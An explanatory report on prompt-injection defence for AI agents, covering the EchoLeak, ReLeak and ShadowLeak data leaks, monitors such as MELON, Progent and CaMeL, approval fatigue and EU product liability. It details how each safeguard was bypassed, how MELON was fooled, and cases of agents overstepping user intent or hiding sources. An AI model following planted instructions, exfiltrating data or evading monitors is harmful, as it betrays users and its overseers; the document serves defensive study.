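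*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) illustrates the blind spot that text detectors share for ordinary-looking business messages. It describes a system of 34 detectors that caught all 20 short texts written to evade one of them, but only 22 of 30 reworded injections in long business documents. The short texts got past one detector and others caught them, but all 34 had less to recognise in the reworded injections.

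Each extra layer also adds false alarms. Five detectors that each independently flag 1% of harmless messages would together flag about 4.9% of them, and about 63% of tasks that involve reading 20 such messages would trigger at least one alarm. Layers can also interfere with one another, which detection rates don't measure. In one case from *DefenseComposer*, with no attacker involved, the agent completed a transaction when each defence ran alone, but when all of them ran together it produced a malformed tool selection and failed.

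## The 2025 data leak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security showed that a single email could send a company's internal data to an outsider through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The email could get past a classifier on incoming text, a filter on Copilot's answers and a restriction in the browser. Safeguards of such different kinds should miss fewer of the same attacks than several text detectors would.

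When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats that the employee can open, and adds what it finds to the model's context. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, so the search may pick up a stranger's message along with internal documents. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' report, explains that instructions in such a message could make Copilot leak anything in its context, including its earlier conversation with the employee.

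Security researchers call this a zero-click flaw because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email in its search. Aim's researchers made this more likely by writing a long email that covered many ordinary office topics, though Ravia gives no figure for how often it worked.

### From report to fix

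Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study that relies on public sources, dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft published its advisory on June 11, and Aim released its findings the same day. The flaw stayed open for about four months after Microsoft learned of it, and customers heard about it only after it was fixed. Security researchers normally keep quiet until a fix is ready, since early publication would help attackers. But this also meant that customers could not take precautions in the meantime, such as suspending Copilot for their directors.

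Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores assume that an attacker needs no account and no help from the user. Neither score reflects whether anyone exploited the flaw.

Nobody has reported a victim. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, whereas SiliconANGLE (2025) reported only that Microsoft had found no evidence of attacks. The second statement is weaker and probably more accurate, because it covers only attacks that would have shown up in Microsoft's records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

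### How each safeguard failed

The first safeguard was a classifier meant to keep injected text from reaching the model. The researchers got past it by wording their email as though the instructions were for the employee and never mentioning an AI system. Nasr and colleagues later got past other detectors in much the same way. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible, and partly blames a shortage of good training data.

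The researchers next had to get past Copilot's link filter. If a link to an outsider's website has confidential text in its address, clicking it sends that text to the outsider, so Copilot removed external links from its answers. But the formatting language it used offers several ways to write a link, and the filter recognised only the usual one. The researchers could now leak text if a user clicked a link. The filter had the same gap for images, so they removed the need for a click by having Copilot include an image instead, which a browser loads automatically.

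The browser then blocked the image because the researchers' server was not on Microsoft's content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load content. The list did include many of Microsoft's own services, and one that belonged to Teams would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, which contacted the researchers' server and passed on the data. The researchers had already found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation first.

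Copilot also normally names the sources of an answer, and seeing the email listed might have made an employee suspicious. But the email contained an instruction not to mention it, which Copilot followed.

Reddy and Gujral conclude that each safeguard failed "under modest adversarial pressure". That fits the classifier better than the list of approved sites. Ravia says the classifier was easy to get past, but that finding a usable service among the approved sites took tedious digging. The researchers could also see which safeguard had stopped their last attempt, so they could solve one problem at a time. Any business can buy Copilot and practise attacks in the same way.

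The failures also differ in how far Microsoft could repair them. The incomplete link filter and the overly permissive list are ordinary programming mistakes that Microsoft can fix permanently, but it can only keep retraining the classifier.

### What customers could do

The researchers knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that could have prevented the attack. Training staff to distrust links would not have helped, because the attack did not require anyone to click one.

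Customers had some influence over how much could leak. A company could decline to buy Copilot, or give it only to staff who handle little confidential material. Microsoft also lets customers attach sensitivity labels to files and use Purview, its data-management software, to restrict which data Copilot uses. These controls don't stop the injection itself, and they only work if somebody has labelled the right files. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some situations, which would mean that customers got the most relevant control only when the flaw was fixed.

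Noticing a leak would have been even harder. SiliconANGLE reports that neither users nor administrators would have seen any sign of it, and Reddy and Gujral compare the leak's appearance to a broken image. On the company's network, the traffic would have looked like a browser contacting Microsoft. A company that decrypts and inspects its staff's web traffic might have found the outsider's address inside the longer Microsoft address, but it would have needed a reason to look. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Reddy and Gujral name a log where a customer could have found the leak afterwards.

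ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT, left customers with even less to inspect. An email with hidden instructions caused ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, connected to a Gmail account, to send inbox data to an outside site. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the records of the user's browser or their company's computers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests.

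Microsoft was by far the best placed to prevent EchoLeak. It ran the classifier, wrote the link filter and the list of approved sites, and operated the Teams service that passed the data on. OpenAI supplied the model, GPT-4, and a model that resisted the instructions would have stopped the attack before it reached the link filter or the list of approved sites. But Microsoft chose that model and decided to put emails from strangers in the same context as internal files.

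Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. In its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, the company told users that they did not need to take any action and that it was publishing the entry for transparency. The GCVE record of the flaw has a dash where the affected version number would normally be, so customers could not check whether they had the repaired version.

### If the operator had built the agent itself

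Microsoft runs the Copilot platform and also fills most of the operator's role. Its customers make a few of the operator's decisions, mainly who gets the assistant and which data it may use. A company that builds its own email assistant on a rented model takes on much more of the operator's role.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An agent the operator builds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what enters the context | Microsoft, within limits the customer sets | The operator |
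| Filtering links and images in answers | Microsoft | The operator |
| Recording outgoing requests | Mostly Microsoft | The operator, if it sets up logs |
| Looking for flaws | Microsoft and outside researchers | Usually the operator alone |
| Repairing a flaw | Microsoft, for every customer at once | The operator |

An operator running its own agent could have stopped this leak by not displaying images. An assistant that sorts invoices loses almost nothing without them, but Microsoft has to serve customers who want charts and pictures in their answers. The operator could also have logged every outside address its software contacted and switched the assistant off the day it learned of a problem.

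But it would first have had to learn of the problem. Aim studied Copilot because so many companies use it, and few researchers will study one firm's invoice assistant for free. The same gap in a link filter could go unnoticed in such an agent for years. Microsoft does offer companies that build agents its defences, including Prompt Shields, a classifier for injected text. As with Amazon's scoring function, the operator's software has to act when Prompt Shields flags something, and the classifier did badly in Shah's test on cloud logs.

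### Microsoft's account of its defences

Two months after the fix, Microsoft (2025) described its approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. It divides safeguards into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic safeguards but says that nobody yet knows how to detect injections with certainty.

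Microsoft uses carefully written system prompts and Spotlighting, its method of marking outside text, to prevent injections. Spotlighting can put random markers around the text, insert a special character throughout it, or encode it in a form the model can still read. Prompt Shields then scans for remaining injections and can alert the customer's security team through Microsoft's Defender products. All of these defenses are probabilistic, so an injection can still get through.

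Microsoft says that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". The company tries to make a successful injection harmless by controlling access, blocking known ways of getting data out, and asking for consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the user has to send it. Microsoft also advises other organisations to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

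This plan is sensible and close to what David C recommends, but EchoLeak is a difficult case for it. Two of the three safeguards that failed, the link filter and the list of approved sites, were deterministic. A fixed rule gives a guarantee only for the cases its designers anticipated, and these rules did not account for some ways of writing a link or for one Teams service. The leak also involved no step that called for consent, because Copilot leaked the data merely by displaying an answer.

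Microsoft also says that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and tries to close the whole class. Its example is a leak through images that the researcher Johann Rehberger reported and Microsoft blocked deterministically. EchoLeak also leaked data through images. On the day EchoLeak was disclosed, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that he had already seen the general pattern in a dozen products.

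### The leaks of 2026

The closest parallel from 2026 is in Copilot itself. On December 3 the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click leaks under the name ReLeak. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. In each, Copilot retrieves an unread email and follows the instructions in it, and Microsoft's classifier fails to stop it. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the three ways out:

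- An image in Copilot's answer caused Microsoft's Bing service to contact an outside server.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link, and Microsoft's own background processing later followed it.
- Copilot ran code that got around the network restrictions of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

The Bing leak is nearly the same as EchoLeak, except that a different Microsoft service fetches the outside address. The other two depend on Copilot's ability to write files and run code. Faisal observes that each ability Copilot gained became another way for data to leave. Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made".

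Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the code flaw, which it rated critical, on September 17, but did not fix the Bing flaw until November 15, at least 87 days after the report. Microsoft again made the repairs on its servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knows of no victims.

SearchLeak, another leak that year, required the victim to click a link, and the injected instructions arrived through Copilot's search function instead of an email. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warns that customers' own link filters might miss it because the link led to a Microsoft domain. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 6.5 and the National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Microsoft's score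 for EchoLeak was the higher of the two, so small differences in these scores mean little.

Willison attributes such leaks to a combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Microsoft has mostly worked on the last of these, and it has to find every route out, while an attacker needs only one. The repeated discoveries suggest that closing these routes one at a time is slow. They do not show that Copilot is less safe than its competitors, since a product with so many business customers attracts more researchers.

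Reddy and Gujral propose separating the first two. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the user asked for it. They ran no experiments, but this would have kept the EchoLeak email out of answers about internal projects. It would help less with a request to summarise the morning's messages, which puts mail from colleagues and strangers in the same context.

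## Checking an agent's actions instead of its reading

Microsoft's classifier screened emails for malicious content before Copilot read them, and researchers repeatedly wrote emails that got past it. A check on actions instead tests whether the agent may take a particular action now, for this user. The stranger's message in the email example might look like ordinary office mail, but a request to summarise the morning's messages gives the assistant no reason to send a contract to an outside address. However the attacker words the message, stealing the contract still requires some action that sends it out.

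*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats injection in agents as a problem of authorisation instead of content. It compares the newer defences to the reference monitor, a 1970s idea for a small program that checks every access to a system and that nobody can bypass or alter.

Developers have tried three kinds of check. They can run the agent a second time without the user's request and compare the results, have a model judge whether each action fits the request, or write fixed rules about tools, recipients and data.

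### Running the agent twice

A hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the planted text and hardly at all on what the user wanted. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turned this observation into a test:

1. The agent works on the user's request until the model proposes a tool call. The harness holds the call back.
2. The same model receives everything the tools have returned so far, but with a neutral task in place of the user's request, such as summarising the material and carrying out any instructions in it.
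3. MELON records the tool calls that the model proposes in this second run. It also keeps those from earlier steps, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting on the attacker's.
4. MELON scores how similar the held-back call is in meaning to each recorded call. If any score exceeds 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, it stops the agent.

If the model proposes emailing the contract to the stranger both with and without the user's request, the proposal must have come from the inbox. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, so different wording in the message doesn't hide the match.

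On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the strongest of four static attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with MELON. The method needs about twice as many model calls and stopped 9 of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these tasks security risks, but a user who keeps a to-do list online would still see stopping them as a false alarm.

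Nasr and colleagues then ran their automated search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, a model on which static attacks had succeeded only 1.3% of the time on average. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence, because some of its texts happened to trigger the malicious call only when the user's real request was present. When the researchers gave the search full details of MELON's design, it soon found texts that told the model to ignore the malicious part if it was writing a summary. MELON's two runs then no longer matched, and the success rate rose to 95%.

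MELON's comparison is simple arithmetic, but one of its inputs comes from a model that has read the attacker's text. The attacker is trying to hijack that same model, so whatever influences the agent can also influence the monitor. Nasr and colleagues find the same weakness in models that grade other models' output for safety.

### A model that judges each action

One remedy is to keep the attacker's text away from the monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the tool outputs or Claude's explanations. If Claude reads a file with a planted instruction to send passwords to a website and tries to follow it, the classifier receives only the user's request and the call that would send the passwords.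 The attacker can still try to influence the classifier through the tool call, which may contain words the attacker chose.

The classifier doesn't check everything. Claude can read files, search them and edit them inside the project folder without approval. For other actions, a quick yes-or-no check comes first, and the classifier reasons at length only about what that check flags. Anthropic published error rates for both stages:

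| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In these cases Claude had gone further than the user wanted, with no attacker involved. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

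*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation, used 128 tasks that were deliberately vague about how much the agent should change. The system let through 81.0% of Claude's dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Some of the misses were file edits that the classifier never checked, but it also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 it did check. Most requests are clearer than these, so ordinary users should see fewer misses. Still, the result shows how much such a judgement depends on the user having said what is allowed.

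Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with the safeguards on. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with the safeguards off, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. The test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, where an automatic review mode cut the success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%. All the test's attacks were static and written for an older Claude model.

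When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there. This makes false alarms tolerable. At a rate of 0.4%, with independent errors, about a third of tasks with 100 checked actions would include at least one, but Claude could normally retry and still finish the task.

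### Fixed rules that a program enforces

A simple program can also decide whether to allow an action, with no model involved at that point. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule names a tool and limits how the agent can use it, such as allowing Slack messages to only one person. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

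Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. Those rules are sometimes too narrow. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must read other messages and post a summary to Slack. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both the Slack post and the forwarding need permissions that the original rules didn't grant.

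Progent lets the model propose new rules but checks them with a solver, a program that can prove logical statements. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the current rules *P* allow, the proposed rules *P′* take effect automatically only if

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*,

which means that they allow nothing the current rules forbid. Any other change needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of changes did. A model that falls for the planted instruction can propose forwarding the inbox but cannot authorise it.

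With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion in this test to imitate a careless user. The solver offers no protection in that setting, so the low rate depends on the model proposing sensible rules. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

Narisetty and colleagues published an independent test in June 2026. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. They took eight user tasks from each of AgentDojo's bank, Slack and office environments, paired them with every attacker's goal, and ran the study three times. They used the standard attack and one they wrote specifically for Progent, which presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would allow it.

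| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

They call the tailored attack adaptive, but it used a single template that nobody revised, so it is a much weaker test than the 800-try search against the detectors. They also suspect that the disguise made the agent less likely to obey the planted instruction at all. The result is encouraging for fixed rules but doesn't show how well Progent would work against a persistent attacker, especially one who uses only the actions the rules already allow.

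Progent also made the agent much less useful here. The agent completed about 26% of its tasks with Progent under the tailored attack, compared with 45.2% without Progent under the standard attack. Runs with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The drop in completed tasks may be partly due to the small model that wrote the rules, since Shi and colleagues saw little loss with GPT-4o. But Li and colleagues also found a sharp drop on their harder benchmark, where the agent has 33 tools on average instead of 20. They attribute it to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for so many tools.

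### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL (Debenedetti and others, 2025) goes further by preventing outside text from choosing actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. For the morning's messages, the plan would be to fetch them, have the second model summarise them, and show the user the result. The stranger's email might distort the summary, but the plan contains no step that sends a contract.

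When a plan includes sending something, planted text could change the address or the contents. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A rule then allows or denies each tool call based on those labels.

How much CaMeL reduces task completion varies widely between tests. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the original evaluation it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it completed 18 of 48 tasks with its data rules switched on. Both papers present rival systems, though *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) reports that CaMeL also did badly on the benchmark by Li and colleagues, completing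 none of the tasks.

The kind of task accounts for much of this variation. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, whereas every task in the newer benchmark does. An agent that must follow the steps on a checkout page cannot plan them all before opening the page. Peters-Gill and colleagues find that their own version of CaMeL reduces performance less as models become more capable, so older results may overstate the loss.

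They also found a gap when several agents work together. One agent fetched details of job applicants from a database, another summarised them, and a third was meant to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. All three used CaMeL, but the third agent received the summary as part of its own instructions. The summary included an instruction planted in the database, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels closed the gap. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels.

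### Limits in two commercial products

Amazon's AgentCore policy controls which actions an agent may take. Since June 17, 2026, customers have been able to include guardrails in these policies, so that AWS screens what the agent sends to its tools and what the tools return. The checks run in a gateway outside the agent's code, so a hijacked agent cannot switch them off, and AWS logs every decision. A rule that forbids mail to outside addresses holds whatever the model does, but one that depends on a guardrail is only as reliable as the guardrail. Neither kind of rule applies to tools that the agent reaches outside the gateway.

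Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* reports that AWS also recommends limiting the agent to the permissions of the employee using it. If a salesperson's agent requests the finance department's invoices, the database blocks the request. This reduces what an attacker can reach, but the agent can still leak any contract the salesperson is allowed to open.

Anthropic puts most of its effort into limits on files and network access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only in its own workspace, and blocks the network by default. Because the agent can do less harm in the sandbox, it asks for approval 84% less often. Claude Cowork, a product for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen. The user's login details stay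 outside the virtual machine.

In one internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting malicious instructions into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent cloud login details to an outside server. Comparing Claude's actions with the user's request would not have helped, because the malicious request came from the user. A sandbox that kept those details out of reach or blocked the outgoing connection would have prevented the leak.

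These limits can leave gaps too. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network rules allowed that traffic. An outside researcher planted a file containing hidden instructions and an access key for a different Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's files to that account. EchoLeak had similarly used an approved Microsoft service. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the session's own credentials, so the rule restricts which account receives the data, as well as which server.

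### An email assistant with two rules

Suppose an operator lets its email assistant write only to existing contacts and requires the user's approval before it sends an attachment. Ordinary software enforces both rules, and the assistant cannot add contacts. Whether the rules stop an attack depends on what the attacker wants the planted message to achieve.

| Attacker's goal | What happens |
|---|---|
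| Send the contract to a stranger | The software blocks the message |
| Send the contract as an attachment to an existing contact | The user decides |
| Paste the contract's text into a message to an existing contact | The message goes out, because it has no attachment |
| Tell the accounts department that a supplier has new bank details | The message goes out |
| Make the assistant report that the contract has no penalty clause | The user reads a false summary |

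The rule on contacts stops mail to a stranger however the attacker words the instruction, even after 800 tries. The rule would be much weaker if the assistant could add contacts, because the attacker would ask for that first. It also doesn't help if the attacker has taken over a real supplier's mailbox.

A more specific rule could catch the pasted contract, for example by requiring approval for any message that contains text from a confidential file. The false bank details are harder to catch because the tool, the recipient and the format are all legitimate. Progent should block the message if the user asked only for a summary. If the user asked the assistant to reply to anything urgent, nothing obvious would lead Progent or a model judging the action to block it. Checking the logs later may not help either because, as Anthropic notes, the log shows only an authorised call after a successful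 injection.

An action check can't stop the false summary, because it involves no unusual action. This is a common way around such defences. Zhu and colleagues found that 73% of 66 attacks that got past MELON worked entirely through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on text from what Progent is meant to stop. An operator that worries about these attacks still has to filter what the agent reads, or have someone check important summaries against the original.

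### Approval by habit

The rule on attachments protects the contract only if the user reads the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those are surely harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands but, as Willison points out, missed the other 11%.

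If users of the email assistant behaved like the testers, they would approve sending about 86 of every 100 malicious attachments, and about 95 once they were used to clicking. The real figures may well be lower. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a name and a file title are easier to judge than a computer command. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier. But the drop in detection over a session is hard to dismiss. A user who approves everything provides no protection, so *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* treats two defences that rely on approval as equivalent to an undefended agent when the user always agrees.

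People do object when the question seems worth their attention. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The operator could therefore ask less often. If the user has already written "send Priya the signed contract", the software can let the assistant send her that attachment without asking again. If the assistant sends 40 attachments a week and the user has named 38 of them, only two requests would remain, each showing a file and a recipient that the user never mentioned.

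## Liability law when a filter misses an attack

Suppose a kitchen-fitting company in Germany uses an agent that reads invoices, compares them with orders and customer files, and pays suppliers. One invoice, apparently from the company's timber supplier, contains planted instructions that the company's detector misses. The agent pays €40,000 to a fraudster and also emails the fraudster the file of a customer, Ms Keller, which includes her address, her bank details and the dates when her house will be empty. The kitchen-fitting company built the agent itself, using a model trained by another company and rented through a cloud platform.

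The fraudster is liable to everyone, but the police may never identify them. The kitchen company still owes the real supplier, because paying a stranger doesn't normally settle a debt. It would like to recover the €40,000 from the platform or the model developer, and Ms Keller can try to claim from all three companies. Their chances depend more on the kind of loss than on how badly the filter performed.

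### Which losses EU product liability covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products even if nobody was at fault. It applies to products placed on the market, or first used commercially, from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, this includes both installed and cloud software, and AI providers count as manufacturers.

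The kitchen company could count as a manufacturer too, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The model is a component of the agent, so its developer can be liable as a component manufacturer. The platform's position is less clear, but it may supply a component or a "related service", which is a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. If the developer is based outside the EU, the model's importer is also liable. A court might have to decide whether a platform that offers such a model to European customers counts as the importer.

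None of this helps the kitchen company or Ms Keller much, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage.

| Loss from a planted instruction | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A company's agent pays a fraudster | No. Only natural persons can claim |
| A private person's assistant pays a fraudster | Probably not. This looks like pure economic loss, which is excluded |
| An agent leaks a customer's file | No. A leak is not "destruction or corruption" of data |
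| The leak causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| An assistant deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| An agent deletes a company's records | No. The data are used for professional purposes |

Pure economic loss is a loss of money that does not result from injury or from damage to property or data. Fraudulent payments and leaks are the obvious aims of an attack on an office agent, and the directive excludes both. EU lawmakers excluded leaks deliberately, distinguishing them from lost data in the recitals and leaving them to data protection law.

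### When a successful injection is a defect

The directive matters more for consumer products. Suppose a planted instruction makes a family's assistant delete photographs that have no backup. The family would have to prove that the assistant was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the recitals mention a cybersecurity vulnerability as a possible defect.

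The supplier would probably argue that nobody is entitled to expect immunity from prompt injection when no product offers it. The directive partly supports this, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. But the test is what the public is entitled to expect, which may be more than the industry currently provides. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so telling users that a filter sometimes fails is not a complete defence.

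The family could argue more simply that the assistant's design was defective because it let the assistant permanently delete the archive without asking anyone. Ordinary software could have required confirmation or kept the files for 30 days. A court could accept this argument without deciding how many injections a good detector should catch.

If the assistant did ask and the family clicked "yes" out of habit, the supplier could try to blame them, because the directive allows a court to reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault. But foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so the supplier would struggle to argue that habitual approval was unforeseeable.

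If a product is defective and a third party exploits the weakness, the supplier still owes the injured person full compensation. This matters for prompt injection because a third party always contributes to the harm.

A detector sold as a separate product is judged more strictly. For a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, a court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. One missed attack would probably not make a detector defective, but some detectors in Liu's study missed nearly all the injections in one of the agent benchmarks, and a company that sold one of those for use in agents would have trouble defending it. Many detectors are free, however, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such a detector into a commercial product is liable for the detector's defects, but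 the volunteers who wrote it are not.

### Updates and undiscoverable flaws

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they placed the product on the market. They cannot use this defence for software that remains under their control, or when the defect is a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have issued one is liable for the damage that follows. A supplier that runs an assistant on its own servers controls it for as long as the service lasts. Microsoft took four months to fix EchoLeak, a flaw that could leak data. If a supplier took that long to fix a flaw that let strangers delete users' files, it could be liable for every deletion in the meantime.

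Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the supplier knew. Researchers have described prompt injection publicly since 2022, so suppliers will find it hard to argue that the general weakness was undiscoverable. They might have a stronger case if an attack used an entirely new way to extract data or trigger a tool.

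### Dividing the claim and proving it

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full amount from any of them. That company can then seek a contribution from the others under national law. A component manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. A model developer would therefore point out that the assistant's maker gave the assistant permission to delete files. The maker would reply that a model that follows a stranger's instructions is itself defective. The family doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the maker of the finished product is also liable for a defective component that it chose to build in.

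The family cannot inspect the model or the filter, so they would struggle to prove their case without help from the court. Once they present a plausible case, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, which might include detection scores, test results and logs. If the supplier does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that what it is asked to presume is likely. The family does not have to explain how the AI system works. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions, more easily if it has detailed records.

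### National laws that are not ready

A directive takes effect through national legislation, and many countries are behind schedule. The law firm Reed Smith surveyed all 27 member states in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). As of August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished legislating, twelve others had drafts, and seven had taken only initial steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

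Germany has since passed its law. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the law passed that month and takes effect on 9 December. Sweden will be late. A parliamentary committee backed its bill on 19 November, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), but the proposed starting date is 1 January 2027. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

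A private person generally cannot enforce a directive against a company before the state has put it into national law. A family in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on the older rules, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The family might also be able to sue the state for the delay.

The national laws will also differ in places. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft has no defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and eight other countries chose to keep it. The directive also lets a larger manufacturer agree not to pass a claim back to a small software company. Germany and Slovakia left that rule out of their drafts, and Germany's government considered existing contract law sufficient. A start-up selling detectors would want to know which country's law governs its contracts.

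Products on the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. An update can bring an older agent under the new rules if it substantially modifies the product, for example by changing its purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and adding a new hazard. Giving a mail-sorting assistant the power to make payments might qualify, but a routine change to a filter probably would not.

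### The AI Act's security and monitoring duties

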